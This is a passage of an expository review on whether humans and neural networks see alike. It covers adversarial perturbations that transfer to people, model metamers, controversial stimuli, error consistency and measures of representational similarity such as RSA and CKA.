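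This is some evidence that people respond to changes in shape, but the correlation between a pair's difference in edges and people's preference was only 0.16. The self-attention networks were also more resistant to noise, so shape was not the only difference. Because both copies had the same target, the experimenters could not reverse the question as they had with cats and trucks. People may have preferred whichever copy had more visible structure, whatever the category.

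### Networks trained to resist attacks

These small effects came from networks with ordinary training. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects from networks trained to resist such alterations.

Engineers make a network robust through adversarial training. They take a training photograph, attack the network in its current state to find a perturbation that raises its loss, and then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photograph, keeping the correct label. They repeat this with fresh attacks throughout training, because a perturbation that worked on an earlier version of the network may no longer work. In symbols, they look for weights θ that achieve

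min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size, and J is the loss for picture x with correct label y. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation of size at most ε that raises the loss most. The engineer then chooses weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimization.

Gaziv and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 and three robust versions, trained with different budgets. They attacked each network separately and showed the resulting pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards. Participants chose one of nine labels, such as "dog", "crab" or "insect". Some attacks were designed only to make the network wrong, and others to produce a particular wrong answer.

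At the largest size limit in the main comparison, perturbations from the robust networks changed about 90% of people's answers. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect. Blending in a photograph of the target category under the same limit did not work either, so the size of the change cannot explain the result.

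The effect was much the same when pictures stayed on the screen for between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on hurried viewing. It also appeared with photographs from the internet and social media, for which people chose the target 55% of the time.

The perturbations were designed without access to people, so the fairest comparison is with another network of the same kind that was also not used to design them. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted such a network. The network adversarially trained with a medium perturbation budget produced the perturbations that were most effective at disrupting people, ahead of those trained with smaller or larger budgets, so more adversarial training did not always bring the network closer to people.

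### Putting the budgets on one scale

The budgets in these studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. Elsayed and colleagues limited the change to any single colour value, as did Veerabadran and colleagues. Gaziv and colleagues limited the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Their largest budget in the main comparison was 30, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

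Each of their pictures had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If an attack spreads the budget evenly, each value changes by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 30 / 388 ≈ 0.077

On the usual scale of 255 levels, that is about 20 levels. This is a kind of average, because an L2 budget allows an attack to concentrate its changes. For the same total, it could change one-ninth of the picture by 60 levels and leave the rest alone. For comparison, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, or 85 levels by the same calculation.

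| Study | Perturbation, in levels out of 255 | Viewing | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 32 per value | 63 or 71 ms, then a mask | Errors 4 to 9 points above the flipped control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 per value | Unlimited, two copies side by side | Predicted choice about 53% to 57% of the time |
| Gaziv and colleagues, standard network | About 20 on average | 200 ms | Almost none |
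| Gaziv and colleagues, robust network | About 20 on average | 200 ms | About 90% of answers changed; 60% matched a chosen target |

The third row is consistent with the first two, even though those experiments also used mostly or entirely standard networks and found an effect, because their tests were more sensitive. A bias of a few points can appear when people choose between two omelettes or barely see the picture, but be far too weak to make someone call a clearly visible dog a crab. The earlier experiments also attacked several networks at once, which may have produced perturbations that transfer better to people.

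An attack's stated budget can understate how much it changes a picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack that was supposed to stay within 8 levels but reached as many as 160. Each of its 20 rounds started from the picture that the previous round had altered, so the changes added up.

### Why the same change can affect both

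Ilyas and colleagues offer one explanation for the difference between standard and robust networks. They concluded from experiments with apparently mislabelled pictures that networks use non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

Suppose a network tells cats from dogs using two scores, one for outline and one for fine texture. Cats average +10 on outline and +1 on texture, and dogs average −10 and −1, so both scores are useful. An attacker who can shift the outline score by at most 1 and the texture score by at most 3 can lower a typical cat's texture score from +1 to −2, but its outline score only from +10 to +9. If the network gives texture enough weight, it will now answer "dog", while a person who goes by outline will still see a cat.

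In adversarial training, the texture of the altered pictures points to the wrong animal, so the network learns to ignore texture and rely on outline. An attacker then has to change the outline to fool the network, which takes a larger change to the image and is visible to people. This would explain why perturbations from robust networks had such a large effect on people and those from the standard network had almost none.

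The small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found are harder to explain. People may be slightly sensitive to some non-robust features. Alternatively, an attack that has to fool several networks and still work after the image is rotated or resized may also change some robust features. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to "higher-order statistics of natural images" that influence both people and networks. These are regularities in the relations among many pixels, such as the way an edge continues across a picture, rather than overall brightness or contrast. The explanation fits the finding that two very different network designs both produce effective perturbations, since both learned from the same photographs. But higher-order statistics include almost everything a visual system could use, so the explanation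 implies that people and networks share some sensitivity to the structure of photographs without identifying which structure. That structure may include non-robust features.

A third possibility is that the attack draws features of the new object into the picture. If a perturbation adds claws and a shell to a picture of a dog, a person who answers "crab" has described the picture reasonably well. Elsayed and colleagues argued that their perturbations were too small to do this, because people with no time limit still saw the original object. That argument does not work for the robust networks' perturbations, which changed people's answers even when the pictures stayed on the screen for 800 milliseconds.

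Attacks sometimes change what an image shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a test in which three people and the language model GPT-4 classified attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 attacked images, or about 28%, to be invalid. In some, the attack had added an object from another category, and in others it had made the original unrecognisable. A network that relabels such an image has not necessarily made a mistake.

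Fort gives a more anecdotal example from a 2024 lecture, where the audience saw two pictures that an attack had altered by no more than 8 levels, along with a short list of possible labels. Most people called the picture of a house a road and the picture of a sea a mountain, as the network had. There were only two pictures, both chosen from successful attacks, so the example shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

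The attack on a robust network followed the network's gradient towards "crab", without using human judgements, and produced a picture that people also call a crab. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect. This is good evidence that the robust network's answer depends on some of the visible features that people use. It is weaker evidence of shared mistakes. Because the attack in effect painted a crab, people may have been right about what the altered picture looked like, and it is misleading to say that they were fooled.

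Painting features of the target into the image cannot explain the biases for images altered by 2 levels, because people saw no new object in them. The evidence therefore consists of two different effects, a faint one that probably reflects sensitivity to subtle structure and a strong one that probably involves visible features of the target.

### Does fooling more networks make a change more visible?

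If perturbations transfer because they contain real features of the target category, the ones that fool the most networks should also be the most meaningful to people. Elsayed and colleagues saw hints of this in earlier attacks. The perturbation that makes a network label the panda a "gibbon" looks like noise even when magnified, and it has limited ability to fool other networks. By contrast, an attack that made networks label a cat as a computer from many viewpoints added shapes that look like computer parts.

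A later, much larger study found no such pattern for visibility. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Half the pictures were unaltered, and the rest came from six attacks that recoloured photographs or edited them with an image generator. All six targeted the same robust network. The researchers then counted how many of four other networks each picture fooled.

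The rank correlation between the number of networks a picture fooled and how real it looked ranged from −0.16 to 0.08 across the six attacks. A negative value means that pictures that fooled more networks looked more modified, but even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ranks. The researchers also tried a seventh attack, which targeted several networks at once to transfer better. People found its pictures about as hard to spot as those from the least noticeable of the other six, but it succeeded against the robust network on only 108 of 2,966 photographs.

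Fazlija and colleagues conclude that fooling networks and fooling people are largely separate goals. They asked people whether a picture had been modified, not what it showed, so their results do not directly contradict the earlier examples. People can notice that a picture has been recoloured without finding it any more like a crab, and they can miss a skilful edit that adds one. The attacks also made large changes to colour and content, whereas the experiments on people's choices used small perturbations. A direct test would attack sets of one, two, five and ten networks, with the same small limit on changes to the image, and measure how often people choose the target category.

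### Evidence from the brain

Researchers can also use recordings from monkeys to test whether a network's features match those of a visual system. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. The two networks were about equally good at predicting how sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, responded to ordinary photographs.

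The researchers then used each network to alter photographs in 11 steps intended to gradually raise or lower a site's activity. In the first monkey, the average correlation between the intended and actual activity was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network's pictures seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, while the standard network's seemed to emphasise local textures such as hair and fur.

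Both networks could predict the neurons' responses to natural photographs, but the altered photographs showed that they relied on different features to do so. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* describes an even clearer separation between prediction and control, in which some networks can predict which pictures from other networks will drive the neurons but cannot produce effective pictures themselves. The networks that fail to control neurons tend to make very fine-grained changes, which is consistent with the idea that they rely on detail the visual system mostly ignores.

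*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) showed how precise this control can be. The researchers recorded from about ten brain sites at a time in three monkeys, fitted a network to the recordings overnight, and showed the monkeys newly altered photographs the next day. The researchers could barely see the changes. One site produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second for the unaltered photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. Across the more general tests, the intended change in activity was about two and a half times as large as the unintended change. But the network consistently overestimated how strongly the monkeys' neurons would respond, so it matched the brain only partially.

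*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) extended the comparison to models of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found the same advantage for robust networks. The study used existing brain scans, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody knew how such targeted noise would affect the brain areas themselves.

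None of these studies measured what the monkeys or people perceived. A perturbation can change the activity of a few neurons without changing the category an animal perceives, so the recordings are more direct evidence for shared features than for shared categories.

### Moving in the same direction without sharing a boundary

Reznik and colleagues point out that, in the transfer experiments, a robust network's perturbation can make people see a crab even if the network and people draw the boundary between crabs and other animals in different places. Similarly, two people can agree that making a fruit yellower makes it more like a banana and still disagree about which fruits are bananas. Reznik and colleagues' own pictures show that such disagreements between networks and people are common when researchers search for them.

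All four networks matched people's choices about half the time on those pictures, which were designed to make robust networks disagree with each other. Ambiguous pictures cannot explain this, because even when all ten people who judged a picture chose the same label, the networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time.

The method also did not guarantee that result for every network, since people could have consistently agreed with one of the four. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one network's preferences and who disagreed with each other as much as real people did. That network then matched the simulated choices 86% to 88% of the time.

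Adversarial training helps a network little with such pictures. The training in this study kept the network's answers stable when the colour values of a photograph changed by up to 4 levels. It did not specify how the network should label a picture far from any training photograph, such as one that falls somewhere between a lion and a golden retriever. Among the study's 17 other robust networks, those that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more.

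Each of the four networks did better on pictures that targeted the others, matching people 65% to 72% of the time. Much of each network's disagreement with people was therefore specific to that network, and the researchers found it only by searching for pictures that caused it. Nobody can yet search an individual person's visual system in the same way, so people may have similar blind spots that these experiments would miss.

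## Which tests show people and networks perceiving differently?

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests of agreement, in which people guessed a network's label more often than chance or leaned towards an attacker's target. Two very different systems can pass such tests if they rely on a few of the same cues. Reznik and colleagues looked for disagreement instead and found plenty. Several other groups have also designed tests to find it.

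### Images that a network treats as the same

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made images that can look nothing like the original to a person but produce almost the same activations inside the network. They call these images model metamers, after the physically different lights that people see as the same colour. Perturbed images are the reverse case, because they look unchanged to a person but get a new label from the network.

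To make one, the researchers recorded a network's activations for a natural photograph at one stage of processing. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step, keeping the weights fixed, to shrink a scaled version of the distance

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

Here f(x) is the list of activations that the photograph x produces at that stage, and f(x′) is the list for the adjusted noise. They kept the adjusted noise only if the two lists matched far better than those of two random photographs and the network gave both images the same label. Each stage works only from the output of earlier ones, so images that match at one stage also match at every later stage.

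Any system that recognises objects has to ignore some differences between images, such as where the light comes from. If people and a network ignore the same differences, people should put a metamer in the same category as the original photograph, even if they can see that the two images differ. Participants therefore only had to choose one of 16 categories for each image.

People could recognise metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the photographs. Their accuracy fell for metamers from later stages and was near chance (about 6%) for those from the last ones, many of which looked like noise. The networks still recognised these images as well as the originals. Feather and colleagues found this pattern in ten standard networks, five of which had learned from larger datasets, as well as in two speech-recognition networks, networks that had learned without labels, and networks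 trained to rely less on texture.

People recognised the late-stage metamers of adversarially trained networks more often than those of standard networks, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Even so, the adversarially trained networks' late-stage metamers were harder to recognise than natural photographs, and having people choose among only 16 categories overstates how well they recognised them. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how recognisable the metamers were was 0.31, which could have been due to chance.

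Much of what a network ignores but people notice is specific to that network, not common to networks in general. Other networks also failed to recognise most late metamers from a standard network, and the metamers they recognised best were the ones that people recognised best.

Individual people may have similar peculiarities, but nobody can yet search for them. Feather and colleagues doubt that they are inevitable, because adversarial training and some design changes reduced them in networks. This argument is reasonable for recognition systems in general, but it is only indirect evidence about people.

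Passing the test would also prove little. A program that only copied its input could not recognise anything, but it would pass perfectly because no other image would produce the same output as the original photograph.

### Large changes that only one side notices

Borji made large changes to pictures that preserved a network's answer but not necessarily its internal activations. On very small photographs, the attacked network stayed 100% accurate while a second network's accuracy fell to about 49%. Random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%. The size of the changes is therefore enough to explain why the pictures became hard to recognise, but not why the attacked network was unaffected. Adversarial training did not prevent this insensitivity to the changes.

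People also ignore large changes, but different ones. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, a review by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment by Hummel and Stankiewicz in which participants learned to identify simple figures made of connected lines. The experimenters then made two altered versions of the figures. In the first, they moved one line, for example from above the line it joined to below it. In the second, they moved two lines but kept all relations of this kind. The second version changed more pixels, yet participants often mistook it for the original and rarely mistook the first. When Malhotra and colleagues trained networks on the same figures, the networks mistook both versions for the original, even after training on such relations.

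Baker and colleagues found a similar contrast with animal silhouettes. They either roughened the outline, which removed small features of the animal's shape, or rearranged its parts, which kept many of those features but destroyed the overall shape. Networks had more trouble with the rough outlines, while people had more trouble with the rearranged parts.

The line figures identify a specific relation that people use and the networks missed. A metamer that looks like noise is less informative, because it shows that the network ignores something important to people but not what that is.

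### Setting two networks against each other

Networks that label ordinary pictures almost perfectly have to agree on nearly all of them, so these pictures can't show which network is more like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, describe a network that tells pets from wild animals by the type of camera used, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. That network could be more accurate than one that relies on the animals' appearance, but less like a person.

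Their solution was to make images on which two networks confidently disagree. Suppose network A should see a 7 and network B a 3. The simplest score for an image x is

c(x) = min{ p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) }

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that A gives to a 7. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities means that the score is high only if both networks are confident. Golan and colleagues used a longer version that also required each network to reject the other's digit, then followed the gradient from random noise towards higher scores. A person who sees only a 7 in the result agrees with A and not B, and a person who sees nothing agrees with neither. Nobody has to decide in advance what the image really shows, as they would with an ordinary adversarial example.

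The researchers compared nine systems trained on handwritten digits. They showed 30 people 720 controversial images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of systems, along with 100 ordinary digits. For each image, participants rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, and they could rate several digits highly or none. The researchers then correlated these ratings with each system's probabilities.

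A generative system best predicted people's answers. It learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the picture. Standard classifiers learn only to map images to labels, and images on which two of them disagreed were usually meaningless to people. Images made with one kind of robust network showed traces of real digits. In a second experiment, with small photographs of objects, a system that combined the generative and classifier approaches did best. No system fully explained people's answers.

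Golan and colleagues tested some other explanations for the generative system's success. The system used a separate network for each digit, but giving a standard classifier the same structure did not make its responses more like people's. Training a classifier on images without digits also did not stop it from labeling meaningless patterns as digits.

This method can rank systems even when all of them are poor models of people. But it can't find mistakes that two systems share, because systems that get an image wrong in the same way don't disagree about it. This is a serious gap if networks tend to make the same mistakes.

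### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a way to measure whether two systems make mistakes on the same items. Two accurate systems will agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated, so the first step is to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

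The first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency is the observed agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong. It is 1 if the two systems fail on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance.

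Suppose a person labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and a network labels 80 correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they would agree on 74%. If they actually agree on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38. They would then both fail on seven pictures, compared with the two expected by chance.

The measure, κ, ignores which wrong answers the person and the network gave. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. A high κ means the two find the same pictures hard, but they may still mistake them for different things.

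Unequal accuracy also limits κ. In the example, even if the network failed on all ten pictures that the person got wrong, it would still fail on ten that the person got right. Agreement could not exceed 90%, so κ could not exceed 0.62. For two systems with equal accuracy, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, by Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), interprets κ as the share of results that one system would have copied from the other if it had produced the rest independently.

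Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard networks on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. People were fairly consistent with each other, and the networks were even more consistent with each other. Consistency between people and networks, measured by κ, was close to zero for the line drawings and the mixed pictures. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were no more consistent with people.

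Later networks are closer to people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports the values below for a standard set of distorted and altered pictures, which people saw for 200 milliseconds. OpenCLIP and ViT-22B are large image classifiers, and Imagen is an image generator that researchers used as a classifier. The third column covers pictures that had the shape of one object and the texture of another. It gives how often each chose the object that matched the shape, out of the times it chose either object.

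| System | Error consistency with people | Followed shape | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring OpenCLIP's input pictures closed more than half of its gap with people, without any new training. Wolff and colleagues explain that people take in little fine detail in 200 milliseconds, so the blur gave the network roughly what people had seen. Part of the gap therefore came from the input rather than from how people and the network recognise objects. This supports Firestone's advice to look for such obstacles before drawing conclusions from a failure.

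The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which by itself makes a higher κ possible. Wolff and colleagues calculated that κ with these participants can be at most 0.67, at an accuracy of 67%, and that it must fall towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A system that made no mistakes would share no errors with people, even if it used all the same features. As networks become more accurate than people, a low κ becomes weaker evidence that the two perceive things differently.

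Other recent tests mostly show a gap too. *HumanVQA*, a November 2026 study of questions about pictures, compared 20 systems with people's majority results. The best system reached a κ of about 0.4. Comparing one participant with the rest gave 0.51 and 0.63 in the two conditions without brief viewing, but only 0.37 and 0.39 when viewing was brief. *LAION-C* (2025), which uses pictures unlike those in networks' training data, found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks and people.

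People also differ a great deal from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) studied how people and 45 vision systems group separate elements into wholes. Agreement between two people averaged κ = 0.49, but pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A κ of 0.3 between one network and one person would fall within that range, so only averages over many people can show a gap between people and networks.

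Small samples add more uncertainty. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 pictures, the margin of error for a single κ can span 0.2. When they recalculated earlier results for 52 networks, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with networks, but most differences between similarly ranked networks could be due to chance.

### Do machines err more like each other than like people?

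Geirhos and colleagues' networks had all learned from ImageNet, which could explain why they made similar errors. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), reports a partial test of this explanation. The researchers trained 13 classifiers on small photographs, some of which people had mislabelled. The classifiers were right 84.5% to 90% of the time and the people about 82%. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as each other and different ones from people, even when the classifiers had different designs or had learned from different people's labels. But they had all learned from the same collection of photographs, so the photographs could still explain the shared mistakes.

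*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found a smaller contrast when comparing networks with monkeys. The networks were about as similar to one another as the monkeys were (average κ of 0.23 and 0.22), while networks and monkeys' brains were less similar to each other (0.13). The paper attributes part of the low consistency between people and networks in the 2020 study to their unequal accuracy.

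Liu and colleagues also found that pictures people labelled slowly or disagreed about were harder for both people and machines. Pictures on which the machines had low confidence were much harder for machines but only slightly harder for people, who did better than the machines on them. Someone who expects machines to fail on pictures that confuse people will therefore predict some errors correctly but miss those on pictures that are hard only for machines.

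### Prediction scores or controlled experiments?

Error consistency and scores for how well a network predicts brain activity each reduce a comparison to one number. Bowers and colleagues, including the three psychologists who challenged Zhou and Firestone, object to judging networks mainly by such numbers. They distinguish prediction-based studies, which measure how well a network predicts responses to a varied set of pictures, from controlled experiments, which change one property of the pictures to test a hypothesis about what information a system uses.

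One system can predict another without sharing its mechanism. A digital clock predicts a mechanical clock perfectly but works differently. Networks often reach the same answers as people in a different way. Malhotra and colleagues added a pixel to each training photograph, in a position that depended on the photograph's category. Networks learned to classify the photographs by the pixel, even when people could barely see it. When shape, colour and texture all indicate the same category, a high score can't show which of them a network used.

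Averaging can also hide the evidence that would settle the question. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to brains and behaviour, includes data from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings to measure how much people and networks rely on shape. The ranking combines all the conditions into one score, which doesn't show how the results for photographs and drawings differed.

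Bowers and colleagues list controlled experiments that standard networks fail. In one, people judge whether the upper of two short vertical lines is to the left or right of the lower one. Putting a square around the lines makes this harder, but adding more squares beside the first makes it easier again, apparently because people group the squares together and see the lines separately. Standard networks do not reproduce this pattern, but an older kind of model designed to group shapes reproduces some of it. That model can't recognise photographs, so it could not be included in the Brain-Score ranking.

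Many researchers published replies, and Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues answered them in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. Several had accused them of wanting to abandon neural networks, which they denied, pointing out that improving such networks was the first of four approaches they had recommended. Three disagreements were more substantial:

- **Whether a model of vision must be able to process photographs.** Spratling called this a minimum requirement. Bowers and colleagues replied that a model's job is to explain findings, and that simple models have explained more of them.
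- **What laboratory findings are worth.** Love and Mok called many of them "cognitive science trivia" and saw little point in refuting models that everyone knows are incomplete. They preferred to ask which model is most probable given the data. Bowers and colleagues answered that the result depends on which data one includes, and that researchers leave out the findings that networks can't explain.
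- **Whether broad tests are still needed.** Golan and 14 co-authors argued that controlled experiments ask precise questions but may miss what makes vision difficult in natural conditions, whereas large sets of natural pictures cover those conditions but may not distinguish between mechanisms. They wanted models to account for both. Bowers and colleagues were not persuaded, because an experiment either manipulates a property to test a hypothesis or does not.

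DiCarlo and colleagues defended open rankings and announced that Brain-Score would add a controlled experiment on how people use the arrangement of an object's parts. They said that some networks came close to human results on it, although the original study had reported that four networks failed. Bowers and colleagues welcomed the addition but wanted the ranking to reflect how well a network explains the effect of each experimental manipulation.

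The later history of Imagen supports their central point. Its high error consistency had led researchers to suspect that learning to generate images makes a system see more as people do, but the score could not test that idea. Wolff and colleagues tested it by varying only the amount of detail in the pictures, and found that shrinking them to 64 by 64 pixels, as Imagen does, was enough to explain its advantage. They noticed the problem only because someone had measured the score, so measuring error consistency and running controlled experiments can work together.

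Some of the failures on the 2023 list are also specific to certain networks. Bowers and colleagues gave reliance on texture as a leading example, citing a network that labelled a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", but ViT-22B and Imagen now classify most such images by shape. Bowers and colleagues also acknowledged some successes, including networks that learned without labels and reproduced human illusions about how glossy a surface is.

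## What do measures of representational similarity measure?

Prediction tasks, altered pictures and counts of shared errors all compare the answers that people and networks give. Researchers can also compare internal representations. They record how a brain and a network respond to a set of items, or infer the human representations from people's judgements, and measure how similar the two systems' representations are. Nobody can match a network's units to brain cells one by one, so most methods compare representational geometry, which is how far apart the items are within each system's representation.

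### From judgements and recordings to distances

The simplest way to estimate how people mentally arrange a set of objects is to show them two objects at a time and ask how similar they are on a rating scale. But people use rating scales differently, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of objects. THINGS, a widely used collection of object photographs, covers 1,854 kinds of object, which form about 1.7 million pairs.

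A common alternative is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three images and picks the one that fits least with the others. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people keep them together, regardless of the third image. If a cat and a dog appear together in 100 trials and people reject the third image in 80 of them, the similarity is 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. The THINGS objects can form over a billion trios, so researchers collect a sample of choices and fit a model that gives each object a position on a set of dimensions.

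The third picture changes what people attend to. In a related task, *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports that participants judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. The question they are asked also affects this. *From photos to sketches* describes the usual practice of giving participants no strategy, so they can use shape, function or anything else. For *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, researchers instead asked separately about objects' appearance, meaning and the contexts in which they occur. A single human similarity score averages over whatever the participants happened to consider.

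Brain recordings avoid the question but add noise. Functional MRI tracks blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, so each picture a person sees produces a pattern of activity across them. Researchers usually measure the distance between two pictures as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their patterns. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, these distances best matched people's odd-one-out choices in object-responsive areas towards the back of the brain. Magnetic recordings, which are faster, began to match the choices 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

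The analysis itself can also create patterns. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the most common way of estimating each item's activity from noisy scans adds false structure to the similarities, especially with functional MRI.

A network is much easier to record. The researcher runs each picture through it and copies the activations of one layer into a table with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. The researcher can also use these activations to run the odd-one-out test on the network. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes the method, which multiplies the activations for each pair of pictures unit by unit and adds up the results. The picture outside the pair with the highest total is the odd one out. The researcher still has to choose a layer, and trying many layers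 and reporting the best one will raise the score.

### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte and colleagues set out representational similarity analysis in 2008, building on older ideas from psychology. It has four steps:

1. Present the same items to both systems and record the pattern that each item produces.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between every two patterns.
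3. List the distances in the same order for both systems, counting each pair once.
4. Correlate the two lists.

According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), the distances show which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down. The method uses only these distances, so it can compare brain scans with recordings from single neurons, or either with a network. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early use, in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared human brain scans with recordings from single neurons in monkeys.

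Suppose people's distances are 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.9 for cat and truck, and 0.8 for dog and truck. A network's distances for the same pairs are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. From closest to furthest, the human ranks are 1, 3 and 2, and the network's are 1, 2 and 3. The usual rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, 1 and −1, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. People and the network agree that the cat and dog are the closest pair but disagree about which animal is closer to the truck.

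An ordinary correlation, which uses the distances themselves rather than their ranks, would be 0.89. It depends mostly on the large gap between the cat–dog distance and the other two, and the disagreement about the truck barely affects it. Neither number means much with only three pairs, because half of all possible orderings give a rank correlation of at least 0.5. Real studies use more items, and even 92 pictures give 4,186 pairs.

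### Three other measures

The most widely used measure for comparing networks with each other is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Let X and Y be the two systems' tables of activations, with a row for each item, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version is

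CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The same number comes from a procedure much like similarity analysis. For each system, multiply every two items' activations together and add them up, as in the odd-one-out method, to get a table of similarities. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

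Procrustes distance works on the items directly. It rescales both sets of activations to the same total size, turns or reflects one set until it lies as close as possible to the other, and adds up the squared gaps that remain:

d² = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖²

Here Q can be any rotation or reflection. If both tables have a total size of 1, d² is 0 when they match perfectly and 2 when they have nothing in common.

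Linear prediction asks how well one system's activations can be reconstructed from the other's. Researchers fit each voxel or neuron in X as a weighted sum of the network's units in Y and calculate the share of the variation that the fit explains:

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

B contains the weights. Unlike the other three measures, this one depends on which system predicts the other, since a network might predict a brain area well even if the brain area predicts the network badly. A network with 4,096 units can usually fit any responses to 1,000 photographs perfectly, so researchers choose the weights using some photographs and test them on others.

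The four measures give different results mainly because they are insensitive to different things. The table illustrates this by comparing the two imaginary banana-recognising networks on a banana, a lemon and a boomerang. One network triples yellowness internally, and the other triples curvature.

| Measure | Changes that do not affect the score | Result for the two fruit networks |
|---|---|---|
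| Similarity analysis with ranks | Rotation, uniform scaling, anything else that keeps the distances in order | 0.5 (1 is a perfect match) |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.45 (1 is a perfect match) |
| Procrustes distance, squared | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.56 (0 is a perfect match) |
| Linear prediction | Any reversible linear mixing of the predicting network's units, including uneven stretching | 1 (a perfect match) |

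Three fruits are too few to test linear prediction, but linear prediction would still give 1 with a thousand fruits, because dividing one score by three and multiplying the other by three turns one network's activations into the other's. The networks hold the same information, which linear prediction measures, but they arrange the fruits differently, which the other measures detect.

The stretching does not affect these networks' answers, but Kornblith and colleagues argue that it affects learning, because training picks up large differences between items before small ones. A network that stretches yellowness would probably learn a new colour category faster than a new shape category. The difference could therefore be important to how two systems extend their categories to new cases.

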